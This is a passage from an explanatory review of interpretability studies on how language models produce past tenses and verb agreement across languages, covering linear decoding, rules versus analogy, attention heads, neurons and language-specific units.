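Instead of looking for a component that changes the verb, some researchers have tried to describe the whole change with one formula. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, start from the vector *s* at the verb's position in a middle layer and predict the final vector from which the model reads its answer:

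final vector ≈ *β* · *W* · *s* + *b*

*W* is a matrix, *b* is a fixed vector and *β* is a number that corrects the scale. To calculate *W*, the researchers measure how a small change in each entry of *s* alters each entry of the final vector, and average the results over eight example words. They then apply the formula to new words to check whether it gives the same top token as the full model. They tested 47 relations, mostly about facts or common sense, and for almost half of the 47 the formula matched the model more than 60% of the time.

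A formula can match a model's answers without reflecting how the model reaches them, so the researchers also inverted it. They calculated how to change one subject's vector to make the model give another subject's answer. For example, the changed vector for the musician Miles Davis should make the model name the guitar instead of the trumpet. They found that such edits can control the model's output.

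Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, asked which part of the formula matters for changes in word form. They tested GPT-J on pairs of words from an existing collection, with 14 relations that involve endings or prefixes and others that involve meaning or facts:

| Version of the formula | Word-form relations | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix and added vector | 95% | 61% |
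| Matrix only | 90% | 40% |

These are the shares of words on which the formula and the model gave the same top token. Adding a fixed vector without the matrix failed on word forms but often worked for facts and meanings.

In the invented example from earlier, a matrix can succeed where addition fails. Adding the fixed vector (0, 0, −2) to (2, 0, 3) left "visit" ranked above "visited" because the signal for the present was too strong. A matrix that reverses the sign of the third entry turns (2, 0, 3) into (2, 0, −3). "Visited" then ranks above "visit" however strong the original signal was, because the change the matrix makes depends on the vector it receives.

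This does not necessarily contradict Merullo and colleagues, who changed verbs by addition. Their vector put the right past form first in only 7.8% of cases, which is weak evidence that addition is enough. They also acted on the last few layers, after the model had brought the verb to the final position, whereas Xia and Kalita's formula has to replace everything between a middle layer and the end. In a normal run, a feed-forward layer can also adjust what it adds to each verb, but the recorded vector is the same for every verb.

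Xia and Kalita also tested plurals in Llama-7B. Across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone matched the model on 56% of words, and the full formula matched it on 68%. The scores may be lower because Llama-7B models these languages less well or because their plurals are less regular. Xia and Kalita did not test verbs outside English or check whether altering the vectors changed the model's answers.

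High scores can also overstate how much of the change in form the formula captures. For nouns ending in "-ness", such as "happiness", the top token from the matrix was just the stem in 35 of 48 cases. If a model writes such a word in several tokens, the stem can be the correct first token, so the formula is scored as correct without producing the ending. For plurals, the top token was the full form in 42 cases and a bare stem in none.

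### What the three methods measure

| Method | Model | Where it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded feed-forward output | GPT-2 Medium | Layers 18–23 of 24 | Right past form first in 7.8% of cases |
| Function vector | GPT-J | Layer 9 of 28 | Right past form first in 19.7% of cases |
| Linear map | GPT-J | From a middle layer to the last | Same top token as the model in 95% of cases, averaged over 14 word-form relations |

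The linear map's 95% doesn't make it a better account of the model than the two vectors. The figure is an average over many changes of word form, so it doesn't measure the past tense alone. The map summarizes what the model does with prompts that require the changed form and include worked examples, whereas the two vectors have to make the model produce a past form when nothing in the text requires one. The map also treats all the layers between the verb and the answer as a single step, so it can't show whether attention heads or feed-forward layers make the change.

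It does raise the possibility that much of the inflection happens early. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) examines why such maps work for some relations and not others. In the model OLMo-3-7B, the map agreed with the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. These differences were largely predictable from how prominent the answer already was in the vector for the country or person before the prompt asked about it (correlation 0.74 across 28 relations). If verbs behave in the same way, the vector for "visit" may already contain "visited" by the middle layers, and the late layers would only have to select it. The study left out verbs because its neutral prompt ("is known for") makes no sense for them.

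Researchers could look for this in Qwen by using the logit lens and a linear map on the same 62 verbs. If a linear map applied to a middle layer's hidden state at the verb's own position gave the right past form, they could zero the early feed-forward layers at that position and see whether the map stopped working. The logit lens at the final position would show whether "visit" becomes the top prediction after the copy heads in layer 21 act, and at which of the remaining feed-forward layers "visited" replaces it.

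## Irregular verbs, invented verbs and verbs split into several tokens

Zhang and colleagues used 62 regular verbs to find the past-tense circuit. Each past form is a single token, so Qwen outputs "visited" whole, as it would "went". The circuit could therefore reflect either a general pattern linking stems to past forms or 62 pairs that the model learned separately.

Irregular verbs and invented verbs, whose past forms no model can have memorised, could help separate these possibilities. Verbs split into several tokens test something different, because the model may actually have to add an ending to a stem.

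### The dispute over the English past tense

Linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people form regular past tenses by rule. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn the sounds of a verb's stem into the sounds of its past form. It handled regular and irregular verbs with the same connections and had no explicit rules. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that people use a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for exceptions. On this view, people recall "sang" from memory, although they may occasionally inflect a new verb that sounds like "sing" in the same way.

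Pinker and Prince also criticized the network's performance, estimating that its strongest output was the correct past form for only about 67% of verbs. Some of its errors were unlike those people make, such as "ated" for "eat" and "pang" for "ping". Children more often add "-ed" to an irregular verb, as in "comed".

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the dispute with a more modern network that reads a stem and writes its past form one sound at a time. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept a tenth for the final test. The network got 98.9% of the unseen regular verbs right and 28.6% of the unseen irregular ones. Most of its correct irregular answers resembled verbs it had learned, such as "retold" and "slung". In all its errors on irregular verbs, it added the regular ending, as in "throwed". A program that learns explicit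 rules got every unseen regular verb right but no irregular ones, not even those in its training data.

The researchers also tested invented verbs, a method known as the wug test after a word in Jean Berko's 1958 experiments with children. For example, people asked for the past tense of "rife" might say "rifed" or "rofe". The network's probabilities correlated with how often people produced each form, at 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. Both correlations were higher than those for the rule-learning program.

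That match was unstable. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network 20 times from different random starting points. Accuracy on real verbs hardly changed, but the correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Treating 50 networks as 50 participants and pooling their answers gave correlations of 0.45 for regular forms and 0.19 for irregular ones. Stopping the training early improved the match, but the networks then got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right.

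Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, trained small transformers on the same task and varied the mix of verbs. In one experiment they kept 129 irregular verbs in each round of training and changed the number of regular ones:

| Regular verbs per round | Unseen regular verbs correct | Unseen irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 58.7% | 32% |
| 129 | 72.7% | 23% |
| 283 | 77.0% | 21% |

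Repeating irregular verbs according to how common they are in English also helped with unseen irregular verbs, but did little for regular ones. Ma and Gao see this difference as a sign that the models had partly learned regularity as an abstract category. In some versions, the model had to label a verb as regular or irregular before writing its past form. When the researchers supplied the correct label, one model's accuracy on irregular verbs rose from 4% to 56%.

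These results don't require two mechanisms, because a single network that relies on similar examples would also do better on a pattern after seeing more verbs that follow it. The test included only 20 irregular verbs, and the match between model and human answers for invented verbs was again weak overall.

All three studies use networks trained only for this task, and they mainly examine behaviour. Kirov and Cotterell acknowledge that they can't tell whether their network has one internal path or two. Corkery and colleagues examined internal vectors and found that verbs with similar final sounds lay close together. This only partly explained the network's choices. For example, the network turned the invented verb "stip" into "stup", although the verbs closest to it were regular.

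### Rules and analogy in a large language model

A model might write "blicked" for the invented verb "blick" by applying a learned rule that adds "-ed", or by analogy with similar verbs such as "kick" and "pick". To separate these explanations, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied a less regular part of English, the use of "-ity" or "-ness" to turn adjectives into nouns, as in "availability" and "selfishness". The choice of suffix is predictable for adjectives in "-able" and "-ish" but varies for those in "-ive" and "-ous".

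They invented 50 adjectives of each type, including "tegornable" and "momogorous", and measured which noun GPT-J considered more probable. They also trained two much simpler programs on words from GPT-J's training data. One learned rules, and the other compared each new adjective with stored examples. The table gives the share of cases in which each program agreed with GPT-J, using the better of two versions of each:

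| Adjective ending | Rules | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The programs perform equally well on the regular endings, but analogy does better on the variable ones, most clearly on "-ous". For "-ive", the difference between the two versions is not statistically significant.

Hofmann and colleagues therefore also looked at word frequency. They argue that if a rule produced the regular nouns, it wouldn't matter how often GPT-J had seen each one. Frequency did matter, even for regular nouns, and they conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules here. But frequency would also have an effect in a model that had a rule and memorised common words as well, so their evidence is stronger against a model that uses only rules than against one that combines rules with memory.

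Both accounts predict the same answer for regular past tenses, as they do for the "-able" and "-ish" adjectives. Adding more regular verbs to Zhang and colleagues' 62 would therefore not show which account fits Qwen.

### Invented tokens

When someone spells out an invented word, the model usually receives it as a string of familiar tokens. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, invented whole tokens instead. They studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next sound rather than the next letter, as in "an hour" and "a university".

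They first trained a classifier to separate the stored vectors of words that start with a vowel sound from those that start with a consonant sound. The training words were ones whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". In Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier then got all 41 exceptions right, including "hour". Two other models gave similar results. The classifier provides a direction **d** in the space of token vectors, which the researchers used to build invented tokens:

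invented token = random word-like vector without its part along **d** + *α* · **d**

Changing *α* makes the token more vowel-like or more consonant-like and leaves everything else the same. Kim and Lee put 500 such tokens into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___" and had the models translate it into English. As *α* increased, all three models shifted from "a" towards "an". The models could not have memorised an article for these tokens, because the tokens did not exist during training.

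The model has to produce the article before the noun. Kim and Lee found that in late layers its internal vector already predicts the noun, and that changing the sound component of this prediction switched the article in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model.

Similar effects appeared in four other languages, each tested with a different model. The Korean and Turkish cases are the most like verb endings, because the form that varies comes after the word that determines it. In Turkish, for instance, the ending meaning "in" or "at" depends on the preceding vowel.

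Kim and Lee call this behaviour rule-like but do not claim that the models contain a symbolic rule. Analogy would also lead a model to favour "an" before a token whose vector resembles that of "apple". Their method would need to change to work for the past tense, because an invented verb token has no past form in the vocabulary. The model would have to write the verb followed by a separate "ed".

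Other recent studies have used languages with more inflection than English. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested language models and people on 30 invented words in each of several languages. A language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did. Languages with many speakers tend to have more text online, so the amount of training data may explain this.

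*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested transformers trained specifically to inflect Spanish verbs. Given two forms of a verb, such as "pongo" and "ponga", the models had to produce a third, "pongas". The test used 15 invented verbs with unusual stem changes, which 107 Spanish speakers had inflected in an earlier experiment. The models learned the irregular pattern in real verbs but did not extend it to the invented ones the way people did.

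Irregular verbs also differ from one another. In a study of the Japanese past tense, *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) traced 30–43% of the remaining errors to one irregular type that made up less than 1% of the data. Removing just this type from the training data improved performance on new verbs more than removing all irregular verbs did. A test that treats irregular verbs as one group could miss such differences.

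### When the ending is a separate token

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains "overhaul" and "ed" but not "overhauled". The prompt becomes "Now I overhaul. Yesterday I also ___", and the model needs two steps:

| Text so far ends in | Next token for the past | Next token for the present |
|---|---|---|
| "also" | overhaul | overhaul |
| "also overhaul" | ed | a full stop, for example |

At "also", the next token is the same for both tenses, so the logit difference is zero, as it is in Chinese. Patching at this position therefore could not identify a tense head. Tense matters only at the second step, when the stem is already in the context and no copy head is needed to retrieve it.

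The components that Zhang and colleagues identified might work differently at that step. Heads 19.4 and 19.5 promote whole words such as "was", which would be wrong directly after "overhaul". To help, they would also have to promote "ed". The late feed-forward layers, which help raise "visited" above "visit" in the single-token task, could no longer replace the stem and would also have to promote "ed". Merullo and colleagues did not test this case, because they chose verbs whose present and past forms begin with different tokens. The logit scores that Gidi and colleagues used for agreement would also be unsuitable for two forms that began with the same token.

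Tokenizers don't always split words where a linguist would. If one splits "overhauled" into "over" and "hauled", the model predicts either "haul" or "hauled" at the second step, much as it predicts either "visit" or "visited". Results for split verbs could therefore depend on where the split falls as well as on the number of tokens.

### How models put the pieces together

A model also has to work out the meaning of split verbs in its input. If "overhaul" in "Now I overhaul" is split into "over" and "haul", neither piece has the meaning of the whole verb, so the model has to combine them. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which a model received as "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes detokenization as a core process in language models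 and compares the result to an internal dictionary, which can include words that have no token of their own.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace it to two stages within layer 1 of Llama2-7B. They found the same two stages in twelve models, spread over one to five layers in models that encode word order by rotating vectors (the RoPE method) and five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

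If Qwen2-0.5B is similar, it assembles the pieces of a split verb long before layer 19, where the tense heads are. The copy heads in layer 21 could then work with a vector for the whole verb. They would still have to promote its first piece, "over", rather than the piece where the model assembled the word. Detokenization explains how a model reads a word already in the text, so it does not explain how the model chooses "ed" when writing one.

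### Reading the verb and its form from each layer

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained simple classifiers on vectors from every layer of 25 models, using text in six languages. The classifiers tried to identify each word's lemma, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. In English, they identified the inflection with about 90–100% accuracy in every layer. Accuracy for the lemma started at 80–100% and fell in later layers. The fall was steepest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

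A classifier can score well by memorising which words belong to which label. To check for this, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label and trained the same classifiers again:

selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with random labels

Selectivity was about 0.4–0.6 for inflection. It was close to zero for word identity, so the high accuracy in early layers may mostly reflect memorised word forms. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, since there are far more words than inflections to choose from.

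Li and Subramani's classifiers, like those in Brinkmann and colleagues' study, use the model's vectors for words it has already received, so they don't show how it predicts the next word. For a word split into several tokens, Li and Subramani used the vector at the last token. If that token is "ed", a classifier could identify the past tense from it alone, even if the model hadn't combined the tokens.

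Li and Subramani also changed the vectors, for example by adding the average difference between "-ing" and "-ed" forms to the vector for "jumped". The classifier then usually labelled the result as an "-ing" form. They did not check whether the models' own output changed. Some models, such as Qwen2.5, compress their vectors into few dimensions in the middle layers. The changes worked less well in those layers, although classifiers could still identify the inflection accurately.

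### An experiment that could separate one mechanism from two

If a model had separate mechanisms for regular and irregular verbs, researchers should be able to damage either one and leave the other working. The accuracies here are invented:

| Part removed | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| A | 50% | 93% |
| B | 94% | 50% |

If removing part A hurt only regular verbs, and removing any other part never hurt only irregular verbs, the regular verbs might simply have been easier to disrupt. Many irregular verbs are very common, so a model may favour their past forms by a wider margin. The comparison would need regular and irregular verbs of similar frequency, with similar logit differences before the ablation.

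Researchers would also have to look beyond the first token. If a model lost its memory of irregular forms but kept the regular past-tense rule, it should write "throwed". If it had no single token for "throwed", it would write "throw" and then "ed". A test that checked only the first token would count this as a failure to inflect, even though it would be strong evidence that the model was using the rule.

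*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a design that could be adapted to compare regular and irregular verbs. The study compares grammars that depend on sentence structure with artificial ones that depend on word position. For each kind, it selects the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect, measures how much the two sets overlap, and then ablates them. It repeats the tests with nonsense words to check whether the neurons respond to grammar or only to familiar vocabulary.

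No one appears to have published such a two-way test for the past tense in a language model. The closest study is *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025), which examines subject-verb agreement. Five heads, three of them in layer 11, were important in every setting, and removing them sharply reduced performance. The circuit for irregular verbs also shared many heads in layers 7 and 9 with the circuit for a complex setting, but some overlap is expected because that setting combined several difficulties, including irregular verbs. The shared heads in layer 11 could serve agreement in general, while other components produce the regular and irregular forms.

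For the past tense itself, the closest evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, whose recorded feed-forward vector raised regular and irregular past forms by similar amounts. We would expect this if a single mechanism handled both. But the vector rarely made the correct form the model's top prediction, and adding a vector that favours past forms could help with both kinds of verb even if the model normally produces their past forms in different ways.

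## Verb agreement in 29 languages: when the same heads are used

Comparing English with Chinese could not show whether Qwen's past-tense heads and late feed-forward layers are specific to English or handle inflection more generally. Gidi and colleagues studied this question using subject-verb agreement, as in Spanish "hablo" ("I speak") and "habla" ("he speaks"). Because many languages have agreement and some lack it, they could test whether a model uses the same attention heads for languages that need the same kind of change.

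### Prompts that isolate the ending

They tested six models from five families: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Even the smallest has about six times as many parameters as the Qwen model in the tense study. With the verb "speak", the English prompt reads:

"Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he ___"

The researchers adapted this template to each language and compared four pairs of subjects: "I" with "you", "I" with "he", "we" with "they", and "he" with "they". The two prompts in a pair differ only in the pronoun.

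They kept only verbs whose two forms differed in just the last token. The Spanish verb "meter" ("to put") passes if the tokenizer splits "meto" into "met" and "o", and "metes" into "met" and "es". The prompt then includes "met", and the model has to predict only the ending. "Conocer" ("to know") fails because "con|oz|co" and "con|oces" diverge after the first token. "Comer" ("to eat") also passes if "como" and "comes" are single tokens, but then the model has to predict the whole verb. The test therefore mixes two tasks, choosing an ending and choosing a complete form, in proportions that depend on how each tokenizer splits each language.

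The researchers also discarded prompts on which the model gave the wrong form, and dropped a language from a model's results if fewer than 50 prompts remained. This left 29 of the original 34 languages. Of these, 24 have agreement, four (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) have none in the forms tested, and English is the intermediate case. The researchers ran patching on 50 prompts for each contrast.

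### Two ways to score a head

Gidi and colleagues patched clean outputs into the corrupted run, one head at a time, and scored the effect in two ways. Minimal-pair recovery is the recovery score introduced earlier, the share of the gap in logit difference between the two runs that the patch closes. Target-logit recovery looks only at the clean answer:

target-logit recovery = average of (logit of the clean answer after patching − its logit in the corrupted run)

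In this invented Spanish example, the clean prompt has "él" ("he"), the corrupted prompt has "yo" ("I"), and each verb form is a single token:

| Run | "habla" | "hablo" | Difference | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 | 9 | 4 | – | – |
| Corrupted | 9 | 12 | −3 | – | – |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 10 | 11 | −1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 11 | 14 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

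Head A moves the model from "hablo" towards "habla", so it scores above zero on both measures. Head B raises the logits of both forms by 2, which gives it the larger target-logit recovery even though it does not help the model choose between them.

Minimal-pair recovery cannot work for Chinese or Swedish because the verb has only one form, which is also why the Chinese tense prompts could not be patched. Swedish, for example, uses "talar" in both "jag talar" ("I speak") and "han talar" ("he speaks"). Target-logit recovery needs only one form, and changing the pronoun can still make "talar" slightly more or less likely. A head that carries this effect gets a score unrelated to choosing an ending.

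Swedish verbs do inflect for tense, since the infinitive "tala" becomes "talar" in the present. But both prompts in a Swedish pair require that change, so patching between them gives little evidence about which heads produce it. Swedish and Spanish could use different heads on this test and still use the same ones for tense.

### Turning heads into a correlation

The scores for one model, language and contrast form a heatmap, a grid with one cell for each head. To compare two languages, the researchers took the absolute values of the scores, wrote each grid out as a list and calculated the Pearson correlation between the lists. They did this only within a model, because heads with the same number in different models don't correspond to each other.

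A few heads with high scores largely determine such a correlation. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and in each language ten of them score 1 and the rest score 0. If two languages share six of their ten high-scoring heads, the correlation is about 0.60. If they share none, it is about −0.01. Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, gave noisier results in the study, perhaps because it gives as much weight to the order of the many heads that barely matter as to the order of the few that matter more.

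Because the minus signs are removed, the correlation compares the locations of the important heads but not their effects. A head that promotes the right ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Polish would count as a match.

### How much the agreeing languages have in common

Among the 24 languages with agreement, the average correlation for minimal-pair recovery was 0.59. It varied with the subjects:

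| Subjects | Spanish example | Correlation in each patching direction |
|---|---|---|
| I, you | hablo, hablas | 0.69, 0.63 |
| I, he | hablo, habla | 0.60, 0.64 |
| we, they | hablamos, hablan | 0.52, 0.50 |
| he, they | habla, hablan | 0.56, 0.54 |

An average of 0.59 is substantial, but the standard deviation was 0.32, so many comparisons fell below 0.3. The high values were not confined to a few closely related languages. However, 20 of the 24 languages are Indo-European (the exceptions are Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish), so the result is weak evidence about agreement in other language families. There is also no baseline from another task. If heatmaps for agreement and for some unrelated change of form also correlated at 0.5, much of the similarity would have little to do with agreement.

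Measured by target-logit recovery, the same languages were less alike and varied more. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads across languages most when restoring the contrast between two endings, and less when making the right word likely in general. Heads like B in the example would produce this pattern if they differed between languages.

The similarity did not depend in any simple way on a model's size or its accuracy in a language, and instruction tuning did not consistently change it. But it tended to rise on both measures across eight checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, taken from 1,000 to 300,000 training steps. For some pairs of languages it rose early and then levelled off, while for others it rose gradually. The model may have merged separate mechanisms as it learned. Or the early checkpoints may have had only weak agreement signals, which would make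 their heatmaps noisy and poorly correlated even if the same heads produced them.

### Languages without agreement, and English between them

Noise also complicates the comparison with Chinese and the Scandinavian languages. In every model family, languages with agreement resembled one another on target-logit recovery much more than they resembled those four languages. The researchers take this as evidence that grammar shapes which heads a model uses.

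However, the four languages without agreement also had low similarity to one another, even though three of them are Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which are closely related and share much vocabulary. If changing the pronoun barely affects the verb's logit, patching can recover only a small effect, and the heatmap may be mostly chance variation, which would correlate poorly with any other heatmap. Researchers could check this by making two Swedish heatmaps from separate sets of prompts. If those two barely correlated, the low similarity between Swedish and Spanish would be weak evidence about whether they use the same heads.

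English allows a better comparison, because the language stays the same while the need for agreement changes. The verb changes between "I speak" and "he speaks" but not between "I speak" and "you speak". In all six models, English was closer to the agreeing languages on contrasts that involve the third person singular than on other contrasts. The difference was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smallest in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

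The script and vocabulary of English are the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the shift. The size of the effect still could, because the model has to change its answer only in the third person singular, and that condition should therefore give the clearest heatmap. The English result fits the claim that models use common heads when a sentence requires agreement, but it needs the same check for noise as the Swedish result.

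### What the heads attend to

The researchers then took the 20 heads with the strongest effects in each condition and measured where they attend when the model is about to predict the answer. The shares in the last column follow from the other two:

| Heads | Pronoun | Other text | Infinitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing languages, minimal-pair recovery | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Agreeing languages, target-logit recovery | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
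| Languages without agreement, target-logit recovery | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

In languages with agreement, these heads put more than a quarter of their attention on the pronoun, as they would need to in order to bring information about the subject to the verb. They put little attention on the infinitive, so they seem to have a different function from the copy heads that English and Chinese share in the tense task.

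For heads that ranked in the top 20 in two languages, Gidi and colleagues compared the three attention shares across the languages. The average similarity was about 0.93, and they infer that the heads play similar roles in both. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each head's profile consists of only those three shares and "other text" is usually the largest, so almost any two profiles will look alike. Even the average profiles in the last two rows of the table, which the researchers describe as a stark contrast, have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.97. Averages are smoother than single heads, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with 0.93. Comparing randomly paired heads would show how much of the similarity is specific to the shared ones.

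The study has other limits, most of which the researchers point out. It covers only attention heads, although feed-forward layers may read and amplify the information from the heads. The prompts resemble a grammar exercise, and most of them name the task, so the heads may differ from those a model uses in ordinary sentences. (The Chinese version gives only the verb and "present tense", without the word "conjugation".) The study also discards wrong answers, so its results don't show how models fail at agreement.

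### One direction for number in English and Spanish

In an earlier study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used more natural sentences and followed the information beyond the heads. They studied how Gemma 2B chooses between verbs such as "has" and "have" when a relative clause separates the verb from its subject. They built similar sentences in Spanish and ran activation patching separately in each language.

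The same three heads stood out in both languages. Heads 13.7 and 17.4 helped the model choose the right verb, and head 17.7 worked against that choice. Head 13.7 had the largest effect. To see what this head wrote at the final position, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In both languages, that direction separated singular subjects from plural ones.

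A few neurons in later feed-forward layers then respond to this signal. One of them, neuron 2069 in layer 13, has a positive value when the subject is plural and raises the scores of words such as "are" and "were". When the subject is singular, its value is negative and it raises the scores of "is", "has" and "was". It does the same for the Spanish verbs in the test. However, its negative values also raise the scores of a few plural verbs in other languages, such as Spanish "continúan" ("they continue").

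The researchers next used the number direction they had found in English to steer the output of head 13.7 while the model processed Spanish. Adding the direction made a plural Spanish verb more likely than a singular one after a singular subject, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions mostly stayed the same. This is stronger evidence of sharing than two similar heatmaps, because it shows that a signal taken from English works as a number signal in later layers when the text is Spanish.

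A similar head appeared in Gemma 7B (head 22.6) and in Gemma 2 2B (head 19.3). In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction flipped the Spanish verb after plural subjects but only weakened the model's preference after singular ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested no models outside the Gemma family and caution that more distant languages may differ.

They also found that the feed-forward network in layer 17 contributed much more in Spanish than in English, and that some of its neurons were not used for English. A model could therefore represent the subject's number the same way in both languages and still use separate neurons to turn it into Spanish words.

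### Neurons for agreement and other grammar

Researchers find less overlap when they look at single neurons instead of heads. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) changed one neuron at a time to the value it would have if the subject's number were different, and measured how far this moved the model towards the wrong verb. They used closely comparable sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and took the 30 most influential neurons for each type of sentence.

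In XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, the lists of agreement neurons for different languages overlapped significantly more than expected by chance, but most of the neurons were used for only one language. Even one or two shared neurons would stand out, because XGLM has 25,600 neurons by the researchers' count, and two random lists of 30 would share 0.04 neurons on average. In multilingual BERT, which fills gaps in a text instead of predicting the next word, languages rarely shared agreement neurons.

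The neurons that XGLM shares across languages also did not seem specific to one construction. Two languages shared about as many neurons when the sentence types differed as when they were the same. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these may be general grammar neurons.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) give some support to the idea of a broad category of agreement. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, they looked in seven models for the 1% of entries in the residual stream that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three kinds of agreement (subject with verb, determiner with noun, and pronouns such as "herself" with the words they refer to) shared 15–23% of these entries with one another but only 6–8% with other phenomena. Different kinds of agreement also overlapped in Russian,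 and in Chinese for kinds that don't involve verbs.

Setting the selected entries to zero lowered the models' accuracy on the phenomenon by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random entries. The drop ranged from 21 points in Gemma to less than one in DeepSeek.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared subject-verb agreement across 57 languages and found that languages with more similar syntax shared more entries. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues had reported a similar pattern for 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. They trained classifiers to identify properties such as a word's number from a model's last layer, and selected the 50 most informative entries for each language. On average, two languages' lists shared about 20% of their entries. In multilingual BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries, the overlap expected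 by chance is about 6.5%. Overlap was higher between closely related languages and between languages with more training data.

Like other classifier results, these don't show whether a model uses the information, but they do compare number and person with tense. The table gives the share of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant:

| Category | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
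|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Person | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Tense | 8% | 23% | 12% |

Number is much more widely shared than tense in all three models. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied only number, so their finding of a single direction may not hold for the past tense.

### Neurons and features that favour one language

Other researchers have looked for the opposite kind of component, one that is active in some languages but not in others. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, gave models Wikipedia text in up to seven languages and recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active. They divided a neuron's activation rates by their total, so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

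entropy = −Σₖ *p*ₖ · log *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the neuron's share of activity in language *k*. The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the activity. For example, a neuron active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 2% of tokens in each of three other languages has an entropy of about 0.40, using natural logarithms, compared with 1.39 for a neuron equally active in all four. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after excluding those that were not often active in any language.

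They then switched off the neurons for one language at a time in Llama 2 70B and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The model's score in each language fell most when it lost that language's own neurons. Without its Chinese neurons, the model answered a question in simplified Chinese with a mixture of traditional characters and English. But the separation between French and Spanish was slight, as losing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score to 2.57, almost as far as losing the French ones did. Chinese and Japanese also shared about a quarter of their neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*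 (2025) points out that the method can label a neuron as specific to several languages at once.

Most of these neurons are near the beginning or end of the network. In Llama 2 70B, the second layer has about 7,000 of them and each of the last four layers has more than 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first layers convert text from each language into a common form, and the last layers convert the result back into words of that language.

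The neurons may respond to a language's script more than to its grammar. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used the same method on Llama and Gemma models and then altered the text. When they wrote Hindi or Chinese in the Latin alphabet, keeping the words and their order, the model used a largely different set of neurons. The overlap between the two sets (neurons in both divided by neurons in either) was typically below 0.3. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the sets much less, and for sparse-autoencoder features in languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap often exceeded 0.7.

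If the selected neurons mainly tracked grammar, shuffling should have mattered more than respelling. The finding also helps interpret the agreement study, because whether a language has verb agreement does not depend on its script. Hindi, Urdu, Greek and Russian all have agreement but use different scripts, while Swedish and Danish lack it but share the Latin alphabet with Spanish, which has it. The gap between the two groups is therefore unlikely to be an effect of script alone.

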